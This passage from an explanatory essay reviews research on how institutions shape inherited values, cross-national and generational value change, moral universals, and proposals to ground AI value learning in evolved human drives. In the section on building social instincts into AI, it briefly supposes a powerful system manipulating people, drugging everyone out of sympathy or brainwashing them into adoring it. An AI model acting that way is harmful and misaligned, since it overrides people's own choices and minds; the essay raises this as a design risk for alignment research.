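| Slave exports and trust in neighbours, across individuals | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.58 |

Only two of the 30 studies had significant results after the full procedure. Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* had earlier reviewed 25 studies and found that simple checks for geographical trends typically cut the estimated effects by more than half.

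Schulz and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They reported that their results generally survived controls for continent and a correction for proximity that Conley had devised. But in Conley and Kelly's simulations, tests using that kind of correction still produced too many false positives when neighbouring places were very similar.

The new results do not refute either study. A p-value of 0.19 means the data cannot settle the question, and Conley and Kelly say they are not trying to disprove individual findings. If the Western Church did change people's psychology, its effects would follow the geography of western Europe, so controlling for geography could remove some of the real effect. Each test also covers only one regression from its study, and others may hold up better. For the slave trade, Conley and Kelly added separate indicators for the regions of the Fon, Yoruba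 and Ibo peoples along with the full spatial controls, and either addition could have weakened the relationship.

Comparing immigrants' children avoids some of these problems because it removes differences between the countries where people now live. But everyone whose mother came from a given country receives the same Church score, and neighbouring countries have similar scores. The thousands of respondents therefore amount to far fewer independent tests of the theory.

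*Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* describes how shared ancestry creates a similar difficulty, even between distant countries. Australia, Canada and New Zealand all inherited much of their culture from Britain. If they are individualistic because of something peculiar to Britain, treating them as independent cases counts the same evidence three times.

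The historical measures are also rough. Schulz and colleagues dated the Church's arrival in European regions by the spread of bishoprics, but a town could have a bishop for centuries while cousins there continued to marry. For the kinship index, they extended data on 1,291 societies to more than 7,000 language groups using relationships between languages. For Italy, Spain and France, they estimated cousin marriage from requests for the Pope's permission, which would miss couples who never asked. Alternative measures of the Church's influence gave similar results, including one based on whether a region belonged in 814 to Charlemagne's empire, whose rulers had helped enforce the marriage rules.

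Cause and effect might also run the other way. Communities that were already moving towards small families may have welcomed the Church, or obeyed it more readily. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out either this or other influences that the Church may have brought with it. There is good evidence for an association between kinship and psychology, but weaker evidence that medieval marriage rules caused it.

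### The Kuba Kingdom

Comparing close neighbours removes much of the geographical problem. In *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017) compared people from the Kuba Kingdom with people from just outside it. King Shyaam founded the kingdom in the early seventeenth century, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It had courts with juries, a police force, taxes and an unwritten constitution, while the independent villages and chieftaincies around it had less developed states. Lowes and colleagues found that, despite their long history of courts and police, people from the kingdom had weaker norms of rule-following than their neighbours and were more inclined to cheat for material gain.

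*The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, a Cato Institute research brief by Lowes and colleagues, suggests that the state displaced people's inner motives for following rules. If the police punish theft, for instance, parents may put less effort into teaching their children to feel that stealing is wrong. On this account, the institution can improve behaviour while it operates but weaken the value that would sustain good behaviour without it.

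The comparison covers only one kingdom, so it can't show which institutions mattered or whether other states had the same effect. The people who formed the kingdom may also have differed from their neighbours from the start. *Genetic legacy of state centralization in the Kuba Kingdom* (2019), which used DNA from more than 690 people in the country, describes how previously separate groups joined the kingdom and mixed. Some of the difference in rule-following could therefore come from this mixing rather than from courts or police.

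### Rice and wheat farms

An ideal experiment would assign people at random to different institutions and wait a generation. The Chinese government accidentally did something close to this, which let researchers test psychologist Thomas Talhelm's rice theory.

Paddy rice once took about twice as many hours of labour as wheat, according to *Relationship between rice farming and polygenic scores*. Scientific American's *Does Rice Farming Lead to Collectivist Thinking?* explains that rice farmers exchanged labour, dredged shared canals and agreed on when to flood their fields. A farmer who fell out with his neighbours could lose help and water. Talhelm argued in 2014 that this is why people from China's rice-growing south think more communally than people from the wheat-growing north. But the north and south also differ in climate, history and, to some extent, genetics.

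In *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, Talhelm and Dong (2024) studied two state farms in the northern region of Ningxia. The farms are 56 kilometres apart and have nearly the same weather, but most of one lies too far above the Yellow River for large-scale irrigation, so it grows wheat while the other grows rice. The farms were founded in 1955 and 1956, and the government sent veterans, urban youth and other citizens to both, apparently without regard to their experience. Of the 234 farmers tested, all but one were born outside the main rice-growing provinces, and about three quarters had grown up on the farms.

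In one task, the farmers drew circles to represent themselves and their relatives. Rice farmers drew themselves smaller, compared with their relatives, than wheat farmers did. A version with friends showed no reliable difference. In another task, the farmers imagined business deals in which a friend or a stranger had behaved honestly or dishonestly, and said how much they would pay to reward or punish that person. Rice farmers favoured the friend more, mainly because they punished the dishonest stranger more harshly. The gap between the farms was about half the gap earlier researchers had found between students in Singapore and the United States.

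In the third task, farmers chose which of two things belonged with a given object, for example whether a rabbit went with a carrot, which it eats, or with another animal. Farmers on both farms mostly matched things by relationship rather than by category, and rice farmers did so slightly more. This difference was statistically significant only after Talhelm and Dong adjusted for characteristics such as age and mothers' education (p = 0.52 before and 0.025 after).

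The effects are modest. Differences between the farms account for about 3 percent of the variation in the family drawings and in loyalty to friends. With four comparisons, a common correction for multiple testing requires a p-value below 0.0125. The family drawings (0.010) and the loyalty task (0.009) just meet this standard, but the thinking task does not. Talhelm and Dong did not register their analysis in advance, and they recruited farmers through division leaders instead of sampling at random.

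A more basic weakness is that the study compared only two farms. A quarrelsome manager or a better road to town could have influenced everyone on one of them, and testing more farmers on the same farms would not remove that problem. The two farms had the same parent organisation and introduced major reforms at nearly the same time, which makes some alternative explanations less likely. Several more pairs of farms would provide a much stronger test.

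Since 2000, water shortages have forced the rice farm to rotate some of its farmers onto dryland crops each year. About 38 percent of those tested had grown no rice that year. How much rice a person had grown made no difference to any of the results. This suggests that farmers were following community norms or long-standing habits, not just responding to their current work. The finding would also fit any other lasting difference between the two farms.

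### Values, beliefs and ways of thinking

Some of the traits in these studies are beliefs about other people, not values. Schulz and colleagues measure "fairness" in European regions and among immigrants' children by asking respondents whether most people would treat them fairly. Someone who answers no may still care deeply about fairness. Trust is also largely a belief about others. An Italian family that keeps its savings in cash may want security as much as a family with a bank account does, but expect the bank to cheat it. A value learner that treated this expectation as a dislike of banks would give poor advice if an honest bank opened nearby.

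The mistrust that Nunn and Wantchekon describe probably began as an accurate belief, since friends and relatives did sell people into slavery. Beliefs can outlast the conditions that justified them, particularly when people who avoid strangers never learn that the strangers are honest. Over time, families may also come to admire caution for its own sake, though a survey question about trust cannot show whether this has happened.

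What people say about the importance of tradition, or about whether children should learn obedience, is closer to evidence of their values. The results for individualism and conformity among the children of immigrants are of this kind, and they are better evidence of cultural inheritance than the comparisons between countries. The loyalty task on the farms also comes fairly close to measuring values. The friend and the stranger have already behaved in the same way, so different beliefs about how honest strangers are should matter less, although a farmer might still expect to need the friend later.

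The evidence that institutions change ways of thinking is weaker. Countries with longer exposure to the Western Church show more analytical thinking, but the data on this cover only 31 countries. The difference between the two farms also depends on statistical adjustments.

Even when a difference clearly concerns values, the data do not show which side is better. Talhelm and Dong call favouring a friend "loyalty/nepotism" because people may see it as either. Jonathan Beauchamp, one of Schulz's co-authors, denies in *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) that weaker kinship is better and says there are trade-offs. A close family, for example, provides a financial safety net that a trusting stranger may not.

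## Which values vary, which change and which recur

Survey researchers have asked people the same questions about family, religion, sex and authority for about half a century, and in that time some values have changed greatly while others have barely changed. Anthropologists have described the morals of hundreds of societies and found that people nearly everywhere approve of the same few kinds of conduct. These findings are compatible because people who approve of the same conduct may still disagree about which kind matters most and who should benefit from it.

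### Values across countries

In 1981 the political scientist Ronald Inglehart was organising survey teams around the world to test whether people think differently as they escape poverty, as Roughly Daily's *Your values become your destiny* recounts. Inglehart believed that people care most about whatever was scarce while they were growing up, and largely keep those priorities as adults. On this view, someone whose family went hungry will tend to value order and obedience to the group, while someone who never worried about food can give more weight to self-expression and personal choice. Prosperity would then change a society's values only after decades, as people who grew up in security replace those who did not. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* describes a rival theory in which values change first and make prosperity possible.

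Inglehart's project became the World Values Survey, which has collected answers from about 450,000 people in 105 countries. Under his theory, countries should become more alike as they grow rich. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested whether this has happened, using 76 countries that took part more than once between 1981 and 2022. They put the answers to 40 questions on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and calculated the standard deviation of the country averages in each wave, which rises as countries grow apart.

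Countries grew apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The average change was small, at about 0.004 per wave, or 0.024 over the whole period, but on some questions it was large. The spread between countries increased by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent on prostitution, 61 percent on euthanasia and 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience. These four, along with divorce, suicide and abortion, were the seven questions with the most divergence. All seven concern how far individuals may depart from what their group expects. Average answers to these questions became more permissive in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa.

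Between the first and latest surveys in each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan. Canada and Hong Kong both became more accepting of homosexuality, but at different speeds. Income per person roughly doubled in both places between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. The average rating of homosexuality as justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened by half.

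The gap between two countries' values can widen before it closes. Suppose approval of a practice follows the same S-shaped curve in both countries, growing by about 10 percent a year at first, but starts 20 years later in one. When approval reaches 5 percent in the leading country, the gap is about 4 percentage points. It widens to 38 points when the leader reaches 50 percent, then narrows to 23 when the leader reaches 95. Hong Kong could be following Canada in this way. But a delay cannot explain why Pakistanis came to put more emphasis on obedience while Australians came to put less.

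Other analyses of the same survey describe a more uniform trend. *Cultures and Persons* cites the political scientist Christian Welzel's finding that "emancipative" values, which favour individual freedom over obedience, rose in almost every country studied, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. *Emancipating Sexuality* reports that the rise continued in the survey's sixth wave, from 2011 to 2014. This is mostly compatible with divergence, because the gaps grow if every country moves but the leaders move fastest. The analyses differ on whether the slowest countries moved at all. Welzel estimated some of the earlier scores by extending later trends backward, because many countries joined the survey late.

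The changing list of countries also complicates Jackson and Medvedev's analysis, so they repeated it with 33 countries that had data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries' values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s. Divergence therefore describes the end of the twentieth century better than it describes recent years. The World Values Survey dates its eighth wave to 2024–2026, and the results should help show whether the gaps have begun to close.

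Inglehart's theory fits some regions better than others. Countries with similar incomes tend to have similar values, and income was the strongest correlate of similarity in every wave. But Jackson and Medvedev found that richer countries had more distinctive values in Europe, with no reliable sign of this pattern in Asia or Africa. Geographical closeness also became a better predictor of shared values, with its standardised effect rising from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh. For example, South Korea and Singapore have more similar values than New Zealand and the Netherlands do. Growing wealth seems to have made values more similar among neighbouring countries but not across the whole world.

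National averages also hide disagreement within countries. Jackson and Medvedev found that disagreement among citizens increased in some countries and decreased in others, with no general trend. Countries with more internal agreement tended to differ more from the rest of the world. Swedes and Norwegians largely agree in accepting divorce and abortion, while people in China and Ghana have formed a consensus around different values. People in India and South Africa disagree more, so their national averages are closer to the world's but may describe few people there.

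### Changing minds and changing generations

A country's average can shift because people change their minds or because new generations with different views replace older ones, as in one version of the food-sharing camp. Demographers call the second process cohort replacement.

American opinion on banning communist books changed almost entirely because younger generations replaced older ones. The General Social Survey, which the University of Chicago has run every year or two since 1972, asks whether public libraries should ban such books. In 1972, 42 percent of Americans said yes, including 55 percent of those aged 45 or older but only 25 percent of those aged 26 or younger. According to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do*, support had fallen to a quarter of Americans 47 years later, although views within each birth cohort had hardly changed.

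Opinion on homosexuality changed too fast for generational replacement alone to explain. Keleher and Smith report that between 70 and 78 percent of Americans said sex between two adults of the same sex was always wrong from 1973 to 1991, and that 57 percent said so by 2004. Downey, in *Sexual morality*, puts the total fall in opposition since 1990 at almost 50 percentage points in 30 years. If adulthood lasts about 60 years, deaths and new arrivals replace about half of all adults in that time. Replacement alone could produce a fall of nearly 50 points only if almost everyone who died opposed same-sex relations and almost everyone who came of age accepted them. Many adults must therefore have changed their minds. Keleher and Smith's analysis of birth cohorts also finds that both replacement and changes of mind had substantial effects. According to Downey (2023), falling religious affiliation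 contributed only modestly.

In the same survey, nearly all Americans say that it is wrong for a married person to have sex with someone other than their spouse, and Downey finds that the percentage has barely changed in more than 50 years. Disapproval of sex between teenagers aged 14 to 16 is almost as common, though it has fallen by about 15 points since 2005. General social liberalisation can't explain both the stable views on adultery and the collapse of opposition to same-sex relations, because the same people gave both sets of answers.

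Even fast changes in values can reverse. In the General Social Survey, opposition to same-sex relations has risen a little since 2020. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who called such relations morally acceptable rose for a long time until 2022, then fell in 2023. A forecast made in 2020 by extending the trend would have been wrong within three years.

### Evidence from interviewing the same people again

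Most opinion surveys question a new sample each time, so researchers have to infer whether individuals changed. Panel surveys interview the same people repeatedly. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used General Social Survey panels conducted between 2006 and 2014, each of which interviewed American adults three times over four years, to try to distinguish lasting changes of mind from temporary ones and from careless answers.

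Suppose that a woman says yes to a question in the first interview and no in the second. If she has really changed her mind, she will probably say no again in the third. If she has a settled view that she reports inconsistently, her first answer tells us as much about it as her second, so the third could equally well be yes or no. Kiley and Vaisey express this as

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's three answers, α is a constant, β measures how well earlier answers predict the last one, and φ is the share of the weight that goes to the second answer. If views are settled, φ is 0.5. If people change their minds and stick with the new view, φ moves towards 1.

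For most of the 183 questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40 percent of questions showed no sign of lasting change. One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all 257 had settled views, about half, or 129, should have repeated the new answer in the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the 18 extra people, less than 1 percent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. That count may be too low, because some of the expected 129 would also have changed their minds. If everyone who had truly changed kept the new answer and the rest split evenly, about 37 people changed their minds, still under 2 percent of the sample.

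The six questions about gay rights were an exception, and all showed evidence of lasting change during a period when leading politicians, including President Obama, endorsed same-sex marriage. Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, also describes the pace of change on same-sex marriage as unusual, since attitudes are generally stable. Support for legalising marijuana also grew quickly in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that mainly to cohort replacement.

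*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* retested the same questions with a different method, counting each question in each panel as a separate case. Of the 536 cases, 71 percent better fitted a model of settled views, 16 percent better fitted a model of lasting change, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions favoured lasting change in every panel where they appeared, all about conduct or possessions: reading a newspaper, going to bars and keeping a gun at home. Support for legal marijuana showed lasting change in at least one panel, so cohort replacement may not fully explain how that support has changed.

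These results support Inglehart's idea that people form their priorities early. On several questions, including whether most people can be trusted, Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change after age 30. But their first method can miss the kind of change that matters most for a whole society. If everyone becomes slightly more tolerant at the same time, the constant α absorbs the shift and φ stays the same. Four years is also a short period for detecting slow change. If 1 percent of adults changed their minds every two years, always in the same direction, opinion would move by 15 points in 30 years.

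Longer studies find more change in individuals, though still not much. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) uses 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries. It finds that adults change in lasting ways, but that these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* covers 609 questions from seven surveys and reaches a similar conclusion. It also finds that lasting change is less common among American college graduates than among other Americans.

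A single survey of people of different ages can't show whether values change as people age or differ between generations. PsyPost's *How your personal values change as you age* describes a study of 80,814 people by Andrés Gvirtz and colleagues, which tested how well people's values predict their age. If 70-year-olds in such a survey respect authority more than 20-year-olds do, they may have come to respect it as they aged, or they may have respected it all their lives because of when they grew up. Today's young people will probably come to respect authority more in the first case, but may not in the second.

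### Seven rules in 60 societies

Evidence about what recurs comes mainly from ethnography, the detailed descriptions that anthropologists write after living among a people. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) uses ethnography to test the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, which are situations where everyone can do better by acting together or by avoiding a fight. If two farmers want the same field, for example, both avoid injury by accepting that whoever already holds it keeps it. The theory predicts that people everywhere will think well of seven kinds of conduct that solve such problems: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and avenging injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting property.

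Curry and colleagues searched the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies, for passages about morals in 60 societies chosen to represent the world's regions. They read 3,460 paragraphs and found 962 judgements on the seven kinds of conduct. In 961 of them, people approved of the cooperative behaviour. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief did not fear others. But in seven other passages the Chuuk approved of respect for property.

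That result is less decisive than the count suggests. Coders could count a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which made approval easy to find, and two of the three coders also helped write the study. The researchers found an average of only 4.4 of the seven rules per society. They found fairness in only 15 percent of societies, partly because they counted only the division of something in dispute, not the praise of sharing common in ethnographies. They found more rules in societies with more text in the archive, so gaps in the record probably explain many of the absences.

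In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the search to 256 societies. They listed words for each rule, such as "give-and-take" for reciprocity and "gallant" for heroism, and counted them in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. The table shows the percentage of societies in which each method found each rule.

| Rule | Human coders, 60 societies | Word counts, same 60 | Word counts, all 256 |
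|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78 | 88 | 80 |
| Helping one's group | 73 | 95 | 90 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 74 |
| Bravery | 53 | 92 | 81 |
| Respect for superiors | 58 | 92 | 84 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 47 |
| Respect for property | 90 | 85 | 78 |

Word counts overestimate how common most of the rules are. Among 2,436 paragraphs that people had already coded, 138 were about duties to family. The program flagged 579 and was right about only 110 of them. The figures for bravery are not directly comparable, because the word list included generosity. Alfano and colleagues argue that the errors should be similar in all societies, and that the rules are therefore about as common in the 196 new societies as in the original 60. This is reasonable, but relying on it makes the larger study weaker support for universality than its size suggests. The strongest evidence is still that almost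 no society condemns any of the seven rules.

Both studies looked only for the seven rules, but morality includes more than these. In comments published with the first study, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that people everywhere also have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban add that some moral rules make cooperation harder, such as bans on selling a kidney to a willing buyer. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* faults the theory for neglecting disgust and purity. Curry and colleagues reply that disgust becomes moral when it helps people cooperate, for instance by keeping corpses from spreading disease. They accept, however, that they have not yet explained sexual morality.

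### Schwartz's circle of values

Shalom Schwartz's theory of universal values describes a different kind of regularity, in how values relate to one another. He gave people a list of values and asked how important each was as a guiding principle in their lives. In a 1992 study of samples from 20 countries, he grouped the values into ten types and arranged them in a circle. Types that people tend to rate alike, such as tradition and conformity, are close together, while types that conflict, such as conformity and the wish to think for oneself, are on opposite sides. Later studies in many more countries found broadly the same circle, although neighbouring types were often hard to separate.

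Countries can share a structure of values without sharing priorities. In two countries, people who care more about obedience than their compatriots do may care less about novelty, which produces the same circle in both. Yet the average person may rank obedience near the top in one country and near the bottom in the other. Schwartz and Anat Bardi later found some agreement on priorities too. In most countries, concern for the people close to oneself ranked near the top and power over others near the bottom. Like the word counts, these ratings cover only the values on the researcher's list.

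### Same rules, opposite verdicts

People can share all seven of Curry's rules and still disagree, as an invented example of two farming villages shows. Each village keeps its grain in a common store. In a bad winter, each village's elders set equal rations to last until spring and appoint a woman to guard the store. Her brother, who fed her family in an earlier famine, asks her for an extra sack because his children are hungry.

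All seven rules bear on her decision. Helping family and returning a favour are reasons to give her brother the grain. Loyalty to the village, fair shares, respect for the elders and the village's ownership of the grain are reasons to refuse. She needs courage either way, because somebody will be furious. In the upper village she gives him the sack, and her neighbours would have despised her for refusing. In the lower village she turns him away, and her neighbours, who would have called the gift theft, praise her. If an anthropologist asked people in both villages whether each rule is good, everyone would say yes to all seven. Those answers wouldn't show which of the 5,040 possible rankings of the rules either village uses.

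The villages could also rank the rules identically and still disagree about who belongs to the group. Suppose both put the village ahead of the family and give members equal shares, and a shepherd who spends each winter in the valley asks for a ration. One village feeds him because it counts everyone who winters there as a member, while the other sends him away because it counts only people born there.

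Similar disagreements appear in the historical and ethnographic record. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator on the first study, recalls that Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian thinker Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right even against his father. Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies rank the rules, but they had the impression that some societies put family before the group and others put the group first. Societies also differ in whom the rules protect. Alfano and colleagues quote an account of the Bedouin in which stealing an enemy's cattle is "not robbery but an exploit to be proud of". On Wogeo, an island off New Guinea, relatives laughed when boys stole vegetables from another village's gardens, and took the thefts as proof of the boys' bravery.

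The seven rules give little guidance on the values that have diverged most. Of the seven survey questions on which countries moved furthest apart, six concern homosexuality, prostitution, divorce, abortion, suicide and euthanasia. The exception is obedience in children, which is close to the rule of respecting superiors. But interviewers for the World Values Survey ask people to choose a few important qualities from a list, so the answers reflect priorities. An Australian who doesn't choose obedience may still expect her son to obey his teacher, but care more that he learns to think for himself.

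## Can value learning rest on evolved human nature?

People in the two grain villages approved of the same seven rules but gave opposite verdicts on the sack of grain. An anchor for value learning should be specific enough to help an AI system choose between actions in such cases, and it should be a part of human psychology that stays the same while cultures change. The main candidates are the moral rules that people everywhere share, inherited drives and social instincts, and the inherited abilities that children use to acquire their values. All three depend on a common human nature, and some philosophers of biology deny that there is one.

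### Whether humans have a nature

The philosopher David Hull argued in 1986 that evolutionary biology is incompatible with the idea of a human nature. Members of a species vary, so a trait shared by all humans and no other animals would be rare, and it could disappear. Species are lines of descent, so biologists don't use a checklist of traits to decide which animals are human. Hull added that people who defend human rights should explain why rights require everyone to be essentially the same.

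Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, accepts this argument against defining human nature as a set of traits that are each necessary and together sufficient for being human. He defends a looser definition, in which human nature consists of the traits that humans tend to have because of how their species evolved. A field guide similarly describes the typical robin, though a robin with one leg is still a robin. By this definition, fear at a sudden noise belongs to human nature, although other animals share it and some people with brain injuries lack it.

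One objection is that everything people have in common would then count as human nature, since even the belief that water is wet depends on an evolved sense of touch. Machery answers that a trait counts only if it has its own evolutionary history as a modification of something older. Human shame probably developed from an emotion in the common ancestors of humans and great apes, but the belief about water has no such precursor. The dispute continues, and according to Goodrich's review of *Why We Disagree About Human Nature*, most contributors to that anthology started from the positions of Hull and Machery.

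A value learner can study Machery's version of human nature but cannot yet use it as a target. Machery holds that human nature can change and that there is nothing wrong with a person who lacks part of it. He gives bias against outsiders as an example of a trait that might belong to human nature.

### Shared rules

The seven cooperative rules are the easiest candidate to document, but the grain store example shows that they give little guidance. They also may not be inherited. People in every society have to share out food and settle who keeps a field, so separate cultures could have found similar rules by experience. In that case, the rules would last only as long as those problems do. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay, in *Mammalian Value Systems*, give the example of a family that flees a war zone and no longer needs the habits that kept it alive there. They suggest that an AI system that solved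 major problems in food or energy production could similarly make some long-standing norms unnecessary.

### Drives shared with other mammals

Sarma and Hay want a value learner to begin with a rough first guess based on emotional systems older than any norm. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven describe seven such systems that all mammals share: seeking (the urge to explore), rage, fear, lust, care for offspring and other loved ones, panic/grief (which a young animal feels when it loses its mother), and play. Their circuits lie mostly beneath the cortex, in parts of the brain that differ less between species than the cortex does.

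A robot that starts with a better guess about what people value can need fewer observations to learn it. For example, a robot that cooks for a family might work out that the cat is nutritious but miss that the family loves it. Suppose each relevant observation, such as a vet's bill or a child stroking the cat, is three times as likely if the family loves the cat as if it doesn't. A robot that starts 99 percent sure that the cat is just food needs nine such observations to become 99 percent sure that the family loves it. A robot that knows mammals form attachments, and so starts at 50 percent, needs five to reach the same confidence. On a farm, the same animal may be both companion and food, so even the better guess may need correcting.

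Sarma and Hay also hope that shared drives could help settle conflicts between cultures. If two friends argue over whether to eat Indian or Italian food because one wants spices and the other wants noodles, a Thai restaurant would suit both. Cultures that seem to hold incompatible values may likewise have compatible needs, and a very capable AI system might find an option that nobody had thought of. Some conflicts have this form, but the one at the grain store doesn't. There is only one sack, and the same drive makes the woman want it for her brother's children and her neighbours want it for their own.

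The two researchers treat mammalian values as only one part of their three-part scheme of human values, and they think an AI system built around that part might or might not come to reflect the cultural part. In a follow-up, *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), they acknowledge major controversies in the underlying science. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), which they wrote with Adam Safron, divides human values differently, with a separate component for what people arrive at by deliberating about their values. People probably inherit that component through culture, and it includes much of what they argue about in politics.

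### From drives to values

A short list of drives could still produce a very long list of values if people derive some values from others. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that they do. He has never had to run from a scorpion in his bedroom, so no record of his behaviour shows that he would object to one, but anybody can infer it from his wish not to get hurt. He expresses the idea as

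V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here V(o) is the total value of an outcome o to a person, and r(o) is how good the person finds it in itself. Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes to the person's prospects for another outcome x, according to the person's own beliefs, and the sum covers every x that o affects. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine but doesn't value vaccination for its own sake, so r is zero. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 percent to 4. Her expected loss from flu then shrinks from 10 to 4, so being vaccinated is worth 6. If she came to believe the vaccine did nothing, its value would fall to zero, although she would care about her health as much as before. An inverse reinforcement learning system that sees her get the vaccine may miss this and infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself.

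So people's values could change with their beliefs while their inherited drives stayed fixed. But culture can shape r as well as beliefs. A dinner guest who has come to care about bringing wine for its own sake has acquired part of his r from other people. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether an AI system should help a smoker to smoke when he wrongly thinks it is harmless, or serve the values he would have if he knew better.

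### Building social instincts into an AI system

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, studies the inherited part of r. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he argues that the brain has a built-in reward function in which pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and dozens of other things are also good or bad. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) places this reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his view that the brain has two interacting systems. One learns from experience, and the other, which is mostly hardwired, sets the goals and rewards for that learning.

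Sarma and Hay would use human drives as a guess about people. Byrnes considers giving an AI system similar drives of its own. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines a future system that learns as a brain does, and asks which instincts its programmers should write into its reward function. He concentrates on four:

- Sympathy Reward, which makes people feel good when their friends are happy and bad when they suffer
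- Approval Reward, which makes people want their friends and idols to think well of them
- Schadenfreude Reward, which makes people enjoy an enemy's suffering
- Provocation Reward, which makes people want to pick fights with enemies

Byrnes would keep sympathy and approval but leave out bloodlust, status-seeking and the two rewards aimed at enemies. He worries, though, that a system without any spite might fail to simulate the feelings of people who have it. He is choosing among human instincts, and the instincts themselves don't determine which ones to keep.

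Even the kind instincts could go wrong in a system far more powerful than the people around it. A system with only sympathy might put everyone on a heroin drip, and one that mainly wanted approval might brainwash people into adoring it. Byrnes hopes that a suitable mixture would lead to something like an honest person's pride in being honest, but he doesn't know what the mixture is. The system would also need to feel sympathy for the right beings. He thinks that faces, voices and ways of moving trigger sympathy in humans, so it reliably extends to relatives and excludes bacteria, while concern for flies varies by person and culture. In the discussion of an earlier essay, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he said he had strong doubts about whether Approval Reward would work in such a system.

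Byrnes also describes a dilemma for any anchor. If programmers fix certain values, such as the belief that torture is bad, they prevent moral growth and may make the system brittle when its understanding of the world changes. If they fix nothing, they can't predict the system's later values. He leans towards fixing nothing, since humanity has always lived that way.

### Inherited rules for acquiring values

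People may also inherit a rule that sets their values according to their circumstances. In the discussion of his essay *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025), the AI safety writer Roger Dearnaley suggests that if people who grow up while their society is in danger consistently value cohesion more and individual freedom less, that tendency might itself be an adaptation. Inglehart's theory that childhood scarcity shapes adult priorities has the same form. With such a rule, values could differ between generations without any change in human nature. The norm psychology that Chudek and Henrich propose would be a broader rule of this kind, though Heyes thinks culture supplies part of it.

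If one sister grew up during a siege and the other in the peace that followed, the inherited rule for acquiring values would explain why the elder wants a strong leader and the younger wants a free press. A value learner that modeled the rule would not treat the elder sister's view as a mistake, and it would predict that the next generation's values would shift if the danger returned. But the rule gives no reason to side with either sister. A government could even exploit it by raising children in fear to make them obedient, and their values would fit the rule perfectly. The rule is therefore more useful for predicting what people will want than for deciding whether to help them get it.

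### Dearnaley's definition of human values

Dearnaley's proposal combines these ideas. He imagines that developers have built advanced AI systems that already want to learn human values, and that the systems ask for a definition. He thinks coherent extrapolated volition is too vague an answer, because nobody knows whether people's idealised wishes would converge, or converge on only one result. He suggests telling the systems that human values are the evolved adaptations that humans, as social animals, have about which outcomes they prefer.

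The definition covers a liking for flowers and mild weather as well as honesty and fairness. It includes what individuals want for themselves and their kin, such as all the money in the town's bank vaults. It also includes the evolved compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that the money belongs to others. Dearnaley grants that evolutionary psychology is far from a full description of these adaptations, and that much of it consists of plausible stories not yet tested. His definition would only give the AI systems a subject to investigate.

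Dearnaley argues that AI systems should serve everyone. He reasons that humans evolved a sense of fairness that gives each member of a group equal standing, and that in a world economy the group is the whole species, with some allowance for pets. He would not count the AI systems themselves. He regards them, like beavers' dams, as tools that an evolved animal makes for its own benefit, and he considers it dangerous to give them moral weight. One commenter replied that a sentient being's suffering matters whatever its origin. Dearnaley accepts that people naturally extend moral concern to intelligent machines, so in this case he would overrule an evolved response.

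Evolved values, on Dearnaley's account, provide only a partial ordering of outcomes, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Suppose they rank three prosperous societies, each with a different balance between freedom and cohesion, above a worldwide famine, and famine above human extinction, but do not rank the societies against each other. Only six of the 120 possible rankings of these five futures fit, so 95 percent are excluded. The remaining six differ only in how they order the three societies, which is what people argue about. With ten acceptable societies instead of three, the partial ordering would exclude more than 99 percent of the rankings but still leave over 3.6 million. Dearnaley expects this, since he thinks different societies suit different circumstances, and he treats the remaining options as design choices.

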